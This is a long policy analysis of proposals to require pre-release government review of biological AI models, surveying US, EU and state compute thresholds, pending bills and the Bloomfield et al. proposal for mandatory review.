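# Mandatory regulation of AI models by compute and biological data thresholds

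## Biological AI models, training compute and sensitive data

Some biosecurity researchers want governments to evaluate certain AI models before their developers release them. Developers would have to submit any model trained with more than a set amount of computing power, or on especially sensitive biological data. Evaluators would assess whether the model could help someone start an epidemic or a pandemic. A legislator considering this idea has to decide which few models, if any, should be evaluated and how officials would identify them.

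On 10 November 2026, Representatives Josh Gottheimer and Mike Lawler introduced the American AI Security Act. MeriTalk's *Gottheimer Pushes Mandatory AI Reviews, CISA Resources* reports that the bill would require developers to give the National Security Agency access to "covered" models before release, and that the agency would look for, among other things, abilities that could assist with biological weapons. The bill goes further than current federal policy under President Trump's executive order of 2 June 2026, which provides for voluntary access and states that it does not authorise mandatory licensing or clearance.

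*Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (Chan, Karatzikos and Georgakopoulos-Soares, 2026) cites a count of 1,107 AI-enabled biological tools across 76 countries, with almost as many released in 2023 and 2024 as in the four years before. Most of these tools pose little risk, and no agency could examine them all, so any rule has to exempt nearly all of them.

### Two kinds of model

General-purpose models, such as those behind ChatGPT and Claude, can do many kinds of task. Developers train them mainly on text, code and images. A student whose bacterial culture keeps failing can describe the set-up to a chatbot and get a list of likely causes to check. Chan and colleagues mention this sort of troubleshooting alongside planning experiments and writing code.

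Developers train biological AI models mainly on biological data, such as DNA or protein sequences, and scientists use the models to predict or design biological molecules. A protein is a chain of amino acids, which biologists can write as a string of letters. A protein model learns patterns from millions of these strings, much as a chatbot learns patterns from prose, and some models can then generate new strings. One model, ProGen, designed new lysozymes, enzymes that break down the walls of bacteria and occur naturally in tears and egg white. Chan and colleagues report that the designed enzymes worked about as efficiently as natural ones in laboratory tests, though some matched natural sequences at only 31% of positions.

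The term "biological AI model" covers several kinds of system. AlphaFold predicts the shape a protein folds into. Evo 2, trained on about nine trillion letters of DNA, can generate sequences as long as a small genome. Chan and colleagues distinguish six achievements: predicting a structure, improving an existing protein, designing a new one, writing a whole genome, building a living organism, and building a dangerous one. They argue that success at an early step is poor evidence of success at the last.

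A handful of technology companies build the leading chatbots, whereas biological models, as Halstead points out in *Managing Risks from AI-Enabled Biological Tools*, come from many research groups in many countries. Those groups usually publish their work for anyone to download. Biological models can also be very cheap to train. In *Towards Responsible Governance of Biological Design Tools*, Moulange, Alexanian and colleagues (2023) estimated that training RoseTTAFold, a popular protein-folding model, would cost about $10,000. Training GPT-4, then the most capable chatbot model, reportedly cost about $63 million.

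The boundary between general-purpose and biological models is somewhat blurred, and becoming more so. Chan and colleagues note that Claude, a general-purpose model, has designed new proteins that later worked in the laboratory. A chatbot can also operate a specialised biological model for a user. The distinction is still clear enough to be useful in policy. The Atlantic Council's *An Update to the Apollo Program for Biodefense* (2026) uses it, and *Deterrence by Resilience* (Sherwood-Randall, McQuade and colleagues, 2026) makes separate recommendations for general-purpose models and biological tools.

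### More people, or worse harm

Sandbrink (2023), in *Artificial intelligence and biological misuse*, attached a different fear to each kind of model.

The fear about general-purpose models is that they could enable more people to do harm. Making a dangerous pathogen takes knowledge and laboratory skill that few people have, and a model might supply some of what a beginner lacks. Researchers use the term "uplift" for how much a model raises a person's chance of completing a harmful task, compared with what that person could do without it. The comparison is essential because much of the information is already in libraries and on the internet.

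Sandbrink uses the example of Aum Shinrikyo, the Japanese doomsday cult. Its lead scientist had a doctorate in virology and the relevant written protocols, but he still failed at a laboratory step needed to make an anthrax weapon. Sandbrink suggests that the scientist might have succeeded with an AI assistant to help him troubleshoot. This is speculation about one man, but it points to the main uncertainty, which concerns tacit knowledge, the know-how that people pick up in the laboratory and seldom write down. An assistant that works in words can pass on an undocumented tweak to a procedure, but it can do much less for someone who lacks manual skill.

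The fear about biological AI models is that they could make worst-case harm more severe. Some scientists hypothesise that natural pathogens face a trade-off between how easily they spread and how badly they sicken their hosts. A good enough design tool might let a skilled group escape this trade-off and make a pathogen that would not arise naturally. In *Examining Biosecurity at the Intersection of AI and Biology*, her testimony to a House subcommittee, Pannu (2025) used the field's phrase for this, "raising the ceiling of harm". The concern is about experts rather than novices, whom Halstead (2024) thought unlikely to succeed with biological tools at the time because using them took both scientific training and programming skills.

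A general-purpose model that could take a plain-language request, choose the right biological tool, run it and explain the result would let more people cause the greater harm that biological tools could make possible. This is the worst of the four combinations in Sandbrink's scheme. Steph Guerra, interviewed for RAND's *Biosecurity in the AI Era* (2026), adds that a model might help someone get past the controls on dangerous materials, even if the weapon is an old one and the person already knows how to make it. Sandbrink's scheme does not treat this danger separately.

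Researchers dispute how much of this has happened. In 2023 Sandbrink called the risks "still largely speculative". Three years later Chan and colleagues found no published study in which AI designed a new human pathogen and a laboratory confirmed that it worked, although they think the barriers are shrinking.

### Why the purpose of a model does not settle the matter

Biologists call knowledge or equipment dual-use when it can be used for both good and harm. The standard example in this debate comes from *AI and biosecurity*, an August 2024 article in *Science* by Bloomfield, Pannu and colleagues. Gene therapy often relies on a viral vector, a harmless virus that carries a working gene into a patient's cells. A model that can design a better vector has learned something about how changes to a virus alter its behaviour. They argue that the same model could help design a more harmful virus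 that escapes immunity from vaccines.

The developer's intentions don't distinguish the beneficial use from the harmful one. Gene therapy needs a vector that the patient's immune system will tolerate, but the same property is dangerous in a virus that causes disease. A law that classified models by their declared purpose would miss this risk, since hardly anyone sets out to publish a weapons tool.

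Reviewers would therefore have to check each model for capabilities of concern, which are abilities that could substantially help cause a large-scale biological disaster, such as predicting which variants of a pandemic virus would spread more easily. General competence in biology, such as extensive knowledge of enzymes, does not count because it may be of no use to a terrorist.

### Compute, weights and data

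An AI model is a long list of numbers called parameters or weights. Training a model means running it on data and adjusting those numbers to improve its predictions. Training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations this takes, measured in FLOP. One FLOP, or floating-point operation, is a single arithmetic step, such as an addition or a multiplication.

*Training Compute Thresholds* (Heim and Koessler, 2024) calculates that one Nvidia A100, a chip common in AI data centres at the time, performs 1.9 × 10^20 floating-point operations (FLOP) if it runs at full speed for a week. At that rate, it would take about ten thousand A100s a year to reach 10^26 FLOP, the figure that recurs in American proposals. Moulange and colleagues estimate that RoseTTAFold needed at most 3.7 × 10^20 FLOP, or about what one A100 could do in two weeks.

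A developer can keep a model's weights private and offer access only through a website or a paid connection, which lets it refuse requests and close accounts. If the developer instead publishes the weights ("open weights"), anyone can run the model on their own machines, alter it and disable its built-in safeguards. Academic biologists usually publish their models because this lets other scientists check the work and build on it. Chan and colleagues report that one analysis closely examined 57 leading biological tools and found that 82.5% were at least partly open. The analysis found no correlation between a tool's potential for misuse and how freely people could get it, which suggests that developers were not holding back the riskier ones.

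Open weights matter more because of fine-tuning, which means training a finished model further on new data. Heim and Koessler estimate that this typically takes about 1% of the compute used in the original training, though they knew of cases well above that. As a precaution, the makers of Evo, the predecessor of Evo 2, left viruses that infect humans, other animals and plants out of its training data. They then published the weights, and within weeks other scientists had fine-tuned the model on viruses that infect people. The viruses belonged to a harmless family and the purpose was benign, but Bloomfield and colleagues conclude that an evaluation has to allow for what others may do to a model after its release.

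What biological AI models could do depends partly on the data available to them. Sensitive biological data is the small share most likely to teach a model dangerous skills, chiefly data that links a pathogen's genes to how it spreads, harms its host or evades immunity. In *Securing Dual-Use Pathogen Data of Concern*, Bloomfield, Berke and colleagues (2026) assume that laboratory data on how each variant behaves gives a model information it would struggle to infer from genome sequences alone. They treat this as a hypothesis and concede that several models already predict how well viruses will fare from sequences alone. They say the vast majority of biological data would remain unrestricted.

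### Why a rule needs a line

If a statute simply required developers to submit dangerous models for review, they would have to find out whether a model was dangerous before they knew whether the duty applied, and finding that out is the purpose of the review. Every laboratory with a protein model would have to run the tests or guess.

A threshold is a line fixed in a rule, and a model that crosses it falls under the rule's duties whether or not it turns out to be dangerous. For that to work, people must be able to check whether a model crosses the line before anyone knows what it can do. Training compute meets this condition. Heim and Koessler note that a developer can estimate it before training starts, from the model's design and the amount of training data, and that the firms renting out the chips can verify it without seeing the model's secrets. The number of users, by contrast, is known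 only after release, and testing capabilities requires a finished model and a good deal of skilled labour. Developers also know about their training data in advance, which is why Bloomfield and colleagues base their proposed threshold on both compute and data.

Other laws also use numerical thresholds to decide where officials should look for harm, not to mark the point at which harm begins. In the European Union, for example, a website with at least 45 million monthly users must assess the risks it poses to society.

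However, compute is easy to check only because it is an indirect measure of risk. More compute tends to lower a model's error rate, a lower error rate tends to bring more ability, and more ability tends to bring more risk, but each relationship is imprecise. Heim and Koessler therefore want compute to serve as an "initial filter" that triggers notification and testing, with any restrictions based on the test results. They were writing about general-purpose models, though, and Halstead considers it an open question whether compute correlates with danger at all in biological models.

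The June 2026 executive order covers models that meet classified benchmarks of cyber capability, according to the consultancy ML Strategies. Such benchmarks measure ability directly, whereas compute and training data are only loosely linked to it. But a developer without access to the classified tests could hardly predict whether the order will cover a model, and cyber capability is an odd guide to a model's ability to work with biological viruses.

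### Four positions

To reduce the danger, a legislator can intervene at several points between the raw data and the finished pathogen. One option is mandatory review, where the law requires a narrow class of models to be evaluated before release and lets an agency impose conditions. Bloomfield, Pannu and their co-authors argued for this in *Science*.

Another option is to restrict access to the most revealing pathogen data. Hostile users would then have less data to train or fine-tune a model, and governments could worry less about open weights.

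A third group focuses on the step where a digital design is made into something physical. Most people who want a stretch of DNA order it from a company. Synthesis screening means checking those orders, and the customers, for dangerous sequences or purposes. Sandbrink considered mandatory screening a very effective measure against misuse of either kind of model. Bloomfield and his colleagues, writing in *Science*, also want it but do not think it is enough by itself.

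These three positions are compatible, and Pannu asked Congress for elements of each. The fourth position is that the law should not require review of models and should leave testing before release to agreements between developers and government.

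## What governments have required so far

In October 2023, President Biden set a separate US compute threshold for biological AI models. President Trump revoked it in January 2025, and no rule in force in December 2026 appears to replace it. The laws governments have passed on advanced AI are aimed at general-purpose models and mostly require developers to assess risks, publish documents and report incidents.

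### The American order of 2023

Biden's Executive Order 14110 directed the Secretary of Commerce to define which AI models companies would have to report to the government, and it set interim thresholds. The general threshold was "a quantity of computing power greater than 10^26 integer or floating-point operations" (Federal Register, 2023). For a model trained "using primarily biological sequence data", the threshold was 10^23, a thousandth as much. Both thresholds counted integer (whole-number) and floating-point operations, so a developer could not avoid the rule by switching from one to the other.

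Heim and Koessler calculate that ten A100 chips, which many universities could afford, could reach the biological threshold of 10^23 FLOP in about a year. RoseTTAFold used less than 0.5% of that amount. Evo 2's developers report that it used about 2 × 10^24 FLOP, roughly 20 times the biological threshold and one-fiftieth of the general one.

A company above either line had to tell the government about its training plans, who held the model's weights, and how it protected both from theft or tampering. It also had to report the results of red-teaming, meaning organised attempts to find a model's flaws and dangerous abilities. Until the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) wrote guidance on such tests, the company had to include results from any it had already run on whether the model made it easier for non-state actors to develop, acquire or use biological weapons. But the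 reporting section did not let officials delay or refuse a release, so the order required much less than mandatory review.

Owners of large computing clusters also had to report if their machines could in theory perform more than 10^20 operations a second. At full speed, a cluster of exactly that size would need nearly twelve days to reach 10^26 operations but only about 17 minutes to reach 10^23. The cluster reports might therefore have alerted officials to a company planning a very large chatbot, but a developer of biological models could pass its own threshold on far smaller machines that nobody had to report.

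The biological threshold also fitted poorly with the rest of the order. The reporting duty applied to "dual-use foundation models", defined as models that were trained on broad data, had at least tens of billions of parameters, and were applicable across a wide range of contexts. A model trained only on DNA would probably not meet that definition, yet the interim thresholds explicitly included such models. The order also required "companies" to report models, but required individuals and other organisations as well as companies to report computing clusters. It left unclear whether universities and non-profit institutes, which build many of the leading biological models, would have had to report those models.

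In the same order, Biden commissioned two studies. The Department of Homeland Security was to identify the types of model that might pose biological and other weapons risks, and recommend how to regulate them. The National Academies were to examine generative models trained on biological data, along with the security implications of pathogen datasets that the government held or funded. The 10^23 threshold was in place before either study was finished.

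### What Commerce did with the biological threshold

On 26 January 2024, the Commerce Department sent a mandatory survey to companies it had identified as likely developers. That September, its Bureau of Industry and Security proposed a permanent rule that would have applied to anyone conducting a training run of more than 10^26 operations (Federal Register, 2024). The rule itself omits the biological threshold. According to the accompanying notes, a "separate survey" would cover models trained primarily on biological sequence data using more than 10^23 operations.

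The Department kept the lower threshold but postponed the biological survey, which would have been harder to administer. The general rule was easy to administer because few firms would meet it. Officials estimated that between zero and 15 companies, all well-resourced technology firms, exceeded the model or cluster thresholds, and that the general survey would take new respondents about 5,000 hours a year in total. A biological survey would have gone to a more scattered group with fewer lawyers and compliance staff.

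Under the proposal, a developer would have emailed the Bureau each quarter about any qualifying training run planned for the next six months. The Bureau would then have sent questions, which the developer would have had 30 days to answer. Under a note in the rule, multiplying two numbers and adding a third counts as two operations rather than one, which can double the total.

The legal basis limited what the rule could do. Biden had relied on the Defense Production Act of 1950, which lets the president collect information from industry for national defence. The Bureau therefore justified its questions on the grounds that military manufacturers might want to build AI models into their products and would need to know whether the models were reliable. It justified the questions about biological weapons on the grounds that the defence industry had to be prepared for misuse by enemies. The power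 to collect information is a weak basis for withholding permission, so a president who wanted mandatory review would probably need a new statute.

Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025, and *Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Development and Use of Artificial Intelligence*, its entry in the AGORA database of AI policy documents, now lists it as defunct. The revocation ended both interim thresholds and the instruction to collect reports. The Bureau had not finalised its rule, so the 10^23 threshold never appeared in a final regulation, and there is little evidence of how many biological developers it would have caught or whether their reports would have been useful.

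### The European Union's test of generality

In the European Union, the AI Act of 2024 sets a lower compute threshold than the American order did, but only for general-purpose models. Article 51 presumes that such a model has "high-impact capabilities" if its training took more than 10^25 FLOP. The developer must notify the European Commission within two weeks of the model meeting that condition, or of learning that it will, and may argue that the model does not pose a systemic risk. Unless that argument succeeds, the developer must test the model, assess and reduce any systemic risks, report serious incidents and keep the model secure. The Act's preamble lists lower barriers to making biological weapons among those risks. These duties have applied since August 2025 and do not require a model to pass a government examination before release.

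The Act covers a genome model only if it is "general-purpose", which requires "significant generality" and the ability to perform a wide range of distinct tasks. In guidelines published in July 2025, the Commission said that, as a rule of thumb, a model is general-purpose if it took more than 10^23 FLOP to train and can either generate language or turn text into images or video. Biden's biological threshold was the same number, but the White House used it to single out specialised models rather than to help identify general ones.

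A model such as Evo 2 easily passes the compute part of the test but fails the other part because it produces DNA sequences. The guidelines allow for exceptions in both directions, so the Commission could still treat a genome model as general-purpose if it displayed significant generality. One argument for doing so is that Evo 2 can both judge the effect of a mutation in a human gene and write a bacterial genome, which a biologist might call very different tasks. But the guidelines exclude models trained for narrow purposes, such as playing chess or modelling the weather, even when they exceed 10^23. A genome model looks more like those than like a chatbot, so it probably falls outside the general-purpose category.

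The Act mentions biological sequences once, in Annex XIII, which lists what the Commission should consider when deciding whether to designate a model as posing systemic risk, even if it was trained with less than 10^25 FLOP. One criterion is the type of inputs and outputs, and biological sequences are given as an example. This gives officials a reason to examine a general-purpose model more closely if it also works with DNA, but it doesn't apply to models that aren't general-purpose. The Act also exempts models developed and put into service solely for scientific research, and many academic developers would say theirs qualify.

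### California, New York and Illinois

California's SB 53, the first American state law of its kind, took effect in January 2026. It defines a frontier model as a foundation model trained with more than 10^26 operations, including any later fine-tuning by the developer. A foundation model must be trained on a broad data set, designed for generality of output, and adaptable to a wide range of distinctive tasks. A model trained only on protein sequences fails at least the first two of these conditions, no matter how much compute it used.

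Developers of frontier models must publish a report when they release one, and must tell California's Office of Emergency Services about critical safety incidents, normally within 15 days. Those with annual revenue above $500 million must also publish a framework explaining how they assess and reduce catastrophic risk. The law defines this as a risk of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, from a single incident. The causes it lists include expert-level help in making or releasing a biological weapon. The law therefore covers biological risk from large general-purpose models but not from specialised models.

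New York's RAISE Act, as amended in 2026, follows the same pattern and uses the same compute threshold, but sets a shorter deadline of 72 hours for reporting incidents. It takes effect on 1 January 2027. Illinois has enacted SB 315. The *Section-by-Section Summary* (Office of Rep. Lori Trahan, 2026) of a federal bill groups SB 315 with the other two as a closely related frontier-safety statute.

A fourth state, Utah, tried to pass a bill with the same compute threshold. HB 286 reserved its strictest requirements for developers with annual revenue of $500 million or more. According to Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026), the bill cleared a House committee without dissent, but the White House then wrote to the state Senate's majority leader that it was "categorically opposed". The bill died in the Senate. The sponsor, the president and the majority leader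 were all Republicans, so a split between the parties cannot have been the main obstacle.

### Bills in Congress

The Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, which Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal introduced in September 2025, comes closer to mandatory review than any of these laws. It would set up a testing programme in the Department of Energy and bar developers from deploying a model trained with more than 10^26 operations unless they took part. Because it defines covered models by compute alone, whether or not they are general-purpose, it would in principle apply to a biological model above that threshold, though Evo 2 was trained with only about a fiftieth of that compute.

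The FRONTIER Act has attracted more attention because it has sponsors from both parties. Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, began with a discussion draft in June 2026 that would also have frozen many state laws for three years. Broadband Breakfast's *AI Preemption Battle Lands in Congress With Substantive Discussion Draft* (2026) reports that the draft would have established the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) in statute. CAISI is the federal body that tests models by agreement with their developers. The sponsors then split the draft into separate bills and introduced one of them, the FRONTIER Act, on 23 July. LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* (2026) records that the House referred it to two committees the same day.

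The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), a bill, uses definitions close to California's. It defines a frontier model as a foundation model trained with more than 10^26 operations, and a foundation model has to meet the same three conditions of breadth and generality. Its definition of catastrophic risk includes help with biological weapons, but only help that "is not publicly available". The bill does not cover specialised biological models, whatever their size.

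The duties increase with the size of the developer:

- Every developer of a frontier model would have to publish a report on its capabilities and risks before or at release, and report critical safety incidents to the Commerce Department.
- A developer with gross revenues above $50 million and at least $1 billion in AI spending over the past three years would also have to publish a risk framework, follow it, and pay for an independent audit every year.
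- Above $5 billion in revenue and $10 billion in spending, the developer would have to retain a licensed "independent verification organization", with continuing access to its records, to judge whether its precautions were adequate.

These financial tests spare smaller firms the cost of audits, but revenue and spending are weak indicators of what a model can do. A small company with a dangerous frontier model would have to meet only the first set of duties.

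According to the summary by Rep. Lori Trahan's office, the Secretary of Commerce could suspend a model's development or release after finding an imminent catastrophic risk. A preliminary order would last up to 45 days and a final order up to 90 days, renewable only if the Secretary made a new finding. Violations would cost up to $10 million a day. This power is meant for emergencies, and no official would routinely examine each new model before release, so the Secretary would most likely learn of a danger from a verifier or the developer.

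Under the bill, the Commerce official in charge could raise the compute threshold by regulation but not lower it, so adding a threshold of 10^23 for biological models would take another act of Congress. The compute count includes both the original training run and any fine-tuning that a developer "applies to a preceding foundation model". On one reading, a small laboratory that fine-tuned someone else's very large open-weight chatbot on virus data would become a frontier developer. The bill would not apply if the same laboratory fine-tuned Evo on virus data, as some scientists have.

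Trahan has since been rewriting the bill. As introduced, it would stop states from imposing new duties on developers in the areas it covers. Her office said this clause was aimed at the laws in California, New York and Illinois. On 19 November she released an outline that would keep stricter state laws in force. Ten days later, Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026) noted that the full text was not out. Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026), in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*, relay a Politico report that the new version would also expand incident reporting and add audits of AI systems that help to build their successors. Obernolte had not agreed to the changes. None of the changes Lau, Frame and colleagues describe would extend the bill to biological models.

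The AI Kill Switch Act bases coverage on cost and revenue instead of computing operations. These tests don't go out of date as chips and training methods improve, but they would work poorly for biological models, many of which cost little to train and earn no revenue.

Another bill, S. 4069 in the Senate, would make biological data easier to use. NIST would set standards for preparing certain biological datasets for AI models, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Artificial Intelligence and Biosecurity Issues* (2026). This is compatible with restricting a small amount of pathogen data, but the two efforts would need careful coordination.

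### After the November 2026 elections

None of these bills had become law by December 2026. In its 16 November update, the Congressional Research Service found that Congress had enacted no legislation giving the government broad authority over AI, either in general or in the biological sciences. In August, Steptoe's *Federal AI Legislative Tracker* (2026), which follows a selection of bills, listed one enacted law, the TAKE IT DOWN Act, which deals with intimate images published without consent. According to *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026), Obernolte hoped in September for a November hearing on the FRONTIER Act and a December House vote on a combined AI package. Any bill not passed by the time the current Congress ends in early January 2027 will lapse.

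They will do so in a Congress that Democrats control. Lau and colleagues give the new majorities as at least 259 to 173 in the House and 56 to 44 in the Senate. Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026) cites an exit poll in which 56% of voters called AI and data centres a crucial or major factor in their vote. Much of their concern was about electricity bills and local construction, so it is unclear how far it extends to testing models for biological risk.

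Trump can still veto a bill. Even if all Democrats voted to override him, they would need around 31 Republican votes in the House and 11 in the Senate. In its March 2026 framework, the administration asked Congress for a "minimally burdensome national standard", and its letter to Utah suggests that it meant this. Crowell & Moring see openings for bipartisan bills on frontier model safety but consider their scope and timing uncertain. A federal law on general-purpose models is possible in 2027, but it would include a separate biological threshold only if a sponsor wrote one in.

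### The research policy of July 2026

A White House policy of July 2026, the Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research, covers experiments rather than AI models. It was issued under an executive order on the safety of biological research. It mainly targets dangerous gain-of-function work, in which scientists give a biological agent new or stronger abilities that could make it more harmful to people.

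According to the Congressional Research Service, the policy applies to research that would create or modify an agent meeting the definition of dangerous gain of function, even if the idea came from a computer. It does not prohibit purely computational research, including the development of models that could design new biological agents, unless the work involves an "entity of concern", such as a country of concern.

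Suppose a university team trains a model to predict which changes would help a virus spread. The policy does not prohibit the team from training the model or publishing its weights if no foreign entity of concern takes part. If a colleague then plans to build one of the predicted viruses, the policy applies to the colleague. This makes sense if the danger begins in the laboratory, and it avoids restricting a great deal of harmless computing. However, the published weights may also reach people who do not intend to follow American research policy.

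A second White House policy, issued in November 2026 on synthesis screening, also places its duties on DNA suppliers and their customers, and not necessarily on model developers.

### No biological threshold in force

The table sets out the main instruments, including those that are no longer in force or have not passed.

| Instrument | Threshold | Biological provision | Main duty | Status in December 2026 |
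|---|---|---|---|---|
| Executive Order 14110 (2023) | 10^26 operations | 10^23 for models trained primarily on biological sequence data | Report training plans, security and test results | Revoked in January 2025 |
| Commerce Department's proposed rule (2024) | 10^26 operations in a training run | Left to a separate survey | Notify officials each quarter and answer questions | Never finalised |
| EU AI Act | 10^25 FLOP, general-purpose models only | No separate threshold; biological sequences mentioned among the criteria for designation | Test the model, reduce systemic risks, report incidents | In force |
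| California SB 53 | 10^26 operations; further duties above $500 million in revenue | Biological weapons count as a catastrophic risk | Publish reports and a risk framework, report incidents | In force |
| New York RAISE Act | As in California | As in California | Similar, with a 72-hour deadline for incidents | Takes effect on 1 January 2027 |
| Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act | 10^26 operations | No separate threshold | Take part in federal testing before deployment | Not passed |
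| FRONTIER Act | 10^26 operations, with tiers by revenue and spending | Biological weapons count as a catastrophic risk | Publish reports; audits and outside verification for larger developers | Not passed; under revision |
| White House research policy (July 2026) | None based on compute | Applies to plans to make dangerous agents, including computer-designed ones | Stop the prohibited research | In force; does not prohibit most purely computational work |

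Other countries do not seem to have set a threshold specific to biological AI models. Britain has no statute that sets a compute threshold for AI models, and its AI Security Institute tests them by agreement with the developers. China's 2023 interim measures on generative AI apply to services that offer text, images, audio or video to the Chinese public, and they exempt research institutions that offer no such service. China's Biosecurity Law, in force since 2021, regulates biotechnology research and the handling of pathogens but sets no threshold for AI models. South Korea's AI Basic Act, in force since January 2026, uses a general compute threshold of 10^26 operations.

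## The case for mandatory review of a narrow class of models

The best-known plan for such a threshold appeared in *Science* in August 2024, while Biden's order was still in force. Bloomfield and colleagues, ten researchers in medicine, public health and law, wanted national governments to make developers submit a few advanced biological models for evaluation before release. Three of the ten had also worked on the paper that introduced Evo, so their own models might one day need review.

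### Which models the proposal covers

A developer would have to submit a model that met either of two tests:

- The developer trained it with very large computing resources, for example more than 10^26 integer or floating-point operations, on very large quantities of biological sequence data, structure data or both.
- The developer trained it with less compute, though still above some minimum, on especially sensitive biological data that are "not widely accessible". The authors' example is new data linking the genes of viruses to traits that would let them cause a pandemic.

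The first test uses the general threshold from Biden's order rather than the order's biological threshold of 10^23 FLOP. The general threshold is very high for specialised models. *Expanding our analysis of biological AI models*, from Epoch AI, a research group that tracks trends in AI, describes the group's database of 1,196 models relevant to biology. Compute estimates exist for only a small subset and range from 10^17 to 10^24 FLOP, with Evo 2 at the top. Based on published figures, the first test would not yet cover any specialised biological model.

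Mandatory review might cover some chatbots. The *Science* paper uses "biological model" for any model that is trained on substantial quantities of biological data or can meaningfully manipulate them. A very large general-purpose model could meet the compute threshold, but it would also have to be trained on enough sequence data to meet the data threshold. Anita Cicero, a co-author, told TIME that reviews should include "highly capable large language models", the kind behind chatbots, as well as biological design tools, but the paper's wording doesn't guarantee that.

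For now, the second test would decide most cases. If a university group trains a small model on public protein databases, the model meets neither test and the group can publish it without review. If the group trains the same model on unpublished measurements of how mutations affect a virus's ability to spread, it probably has to submit the model for review. But if another laboratory has already published those measurements, the data are widely accessible and the group no longer seems to have to submit the model, even though its capabilities are the same.

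This has some logic, because reviewing one model achieves little if anyone can download the data and train another. But it also means the second test works only while someone restricts access to the data. Several of the same researchers have since proposed Biosecurity Data Levels, a set of access controls for pathogen data, which would help.

The paper does not specify the details that would be hardest to draft: how much biological data counts as "very large", how much compute would be enough under the second test, and who would decide which data are sensitive.

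### From submission to release

In the United States, Congress would give a federal agency the power to require an independent evaluation. The authors did not choose the agency, but they wanted it to design the tests with the US AI Safety Institute, which the Trump administration has since renamed CAISI. The requirement would apply to both companies and universities, regardless of who funded the research. Federal research rules often apply only to recipients of federal funding, and the authors expected industry to build a growing share of the leading biological models as training became more expensive.

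The evaluators would assess whether the model could plausibly help someone make a pathogen spread more easily, cause worse disease, or evade the immune system or the drugs and vaccines used against it. Officials would decide before the test what result counted as a meaningful increase in capability, so that a developer would not face a standard invented afterward.

If a model showed dangerous abilities, the agency could limit who had access to it. It could also require the developer to keep the weights private and offer the model only online, through an application programming interface (API).

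Officials would make these decisions "with a presumption toward openness", so the agency would need a reason to restrict a model, rather than the developer having to prove it safe to publish. The proposal does not specify how strong that reason would have to be. It also sets no deadline for the review, although it calls for enough funding for the agency to work quickly. Both omissions matter to academics, who could lose credit for a discovery if a rival published during a long review.

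The agency could also redraw the class of models as the technology changed, with "sufficient, although not unlimited, flexibility". It might add models that can run laboratory experiments by themselves, even if their developers never trained them on biological data. This power would be hard to write into law, because Congress would have no assurance that the class would stay narrow if the agency could add any model, but without any power to change the class, the agency would be enforcing a guess made in 2024. The FRONTIER Act deals with this problem by letting officials raise its compute threshold but not lower it.

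### The argument for compulsion

Bloomfield and colleagues argue that review should be mandatory because the possible harm is large, a release is hard to undo, self-policing is weak, and governments already review other kinds of risky research.

They do not claim that the danger has arrived. In 2024 they thought biological models might be unable to contribute substantially to a new pandemic pathogen, partly because models trained on natural pathogens may struggle to design anything very different from them. But they expected good data on what makes pathogens dangerous, which scientists could already produce, to become cheaper and more plentiful. Automated laboratories might eventually test a model's designs and feed the results back into its training. Cicero told TIME that biological risks from AI could materialise "within the next 20 years, and maybe even much less". She worried about accidents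 as well as terrorists, since a well-meaning researcher could create a pathogen that escaped.

If the harm is a pandemic, even a small chance of preventing one could justify reviewing a handful of models. But the proposal includes no estimate of that chance, and a legislator would want one before deciding how much delay to impose on useful research.

The argument that a release cannot be undone is much stronger for open-weight models. A developer cannot recall copies of published weights, but it can withdraw access to an API within hours, though it cannot recall any designs that users have already obtained. Epoch AI found that about 23% of the models in its database had open weights and only 3.8% were available solely through an API. A narrower law might require review only before a developer publishes weights.

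The paper's objections to self-policing are that academics are under pressure to publish quickly, that people who build biological models often know little about biosecurity, and that nobody has agreed on a standard way to assess the risks. A government agency would face this last problem too. Pannu told Congress in December 2025 that there was no shared understanding of which capabilities matter, how to test for them, or what to do about them. A law could give an agency the money and the duty to work these things out, but doing so would take time.

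Competition creates a different incentive problem for companies. An earlier version of Anthropic's safety policy committed it to reducing the risk from its own models to acceptable levels whatever its rivals did. Anthropic later changed this, citing a "collective action problem" in which the overall risk depends on several developers and no single company can control it. Critics may see this as an excuse. Either way, the company decided it could not keep a commitment to restrain itself regardless of its competitors, which is some evidence for a rule that binds them all.

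### The argument from precedent

Governments already require scientists to submit some research for approval. Committees review studies on human subjects before they begin, and similar rules protect laboratory animals. The US Food and Drug Administration requires the human trials behind a new drug to meet ethical standards, even if a private company pays for them. The federal government has also overseen a tiny fraction of life sciences research, known as dual-use research of concern, because it could lead to serious harm as well as benefit. Bloomfield and colleagues note that we do not rely on scientists' ethics alone to keep live Ebola virus contained.

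These examples show that research can continue under advance review, and that officials can pick out a small group of risky projects while leaving the rest alone. They offer less guidance on how to review an AI model. An ethics committee reads a plan that says what the researchers will do and to whom, but a reviewer of a model has no such plan and has to guess what strangers might do with it.

American oversight of dangerous biology is limited. According to the Congressional Research Service, the only overarching federal law on biosafety and biosecurity with enforceable penalties is the Federal Select Agent Program, which covers only certain agents and toxins. Beyond that, laboratories follow a mixture of other laws, official guidance and self-governance. A statute that covered biological models regardless of funding would therefore be stricter, in some respects, than the rules for many experiments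 with real microbes. Supporters could reply that the rules for experiments are too weak.

Existing review also starts later. Pannu told Congress that the National Institutes of Health's biosafety guidelines assume a researcher has deliberately chosen each genetic change. A generative model proposes the changes itself and may draw on anything in its training data. She wants the guidelines to specify when a human biosafety expert must examine such designs. That would catch a dangerous design before a law-abiding scientist built it, but it would not stop people who had downloaded the model and did not submit their designs for review.

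### How far voluntary practice goes

In October 2023, the University of Washington's Institute for Protein Design held a summit on AI safety that led to a set of voluntary commitments, Responsible AI x Biodesign. More than 100 scientists from over 20 countries had signed the commitments when UW Medicine published *Protein designers join call for responsible AI development*. By August 2024, according to TIME, there were 175 signatories, including people from Harvard, Moderna and Microsoft.

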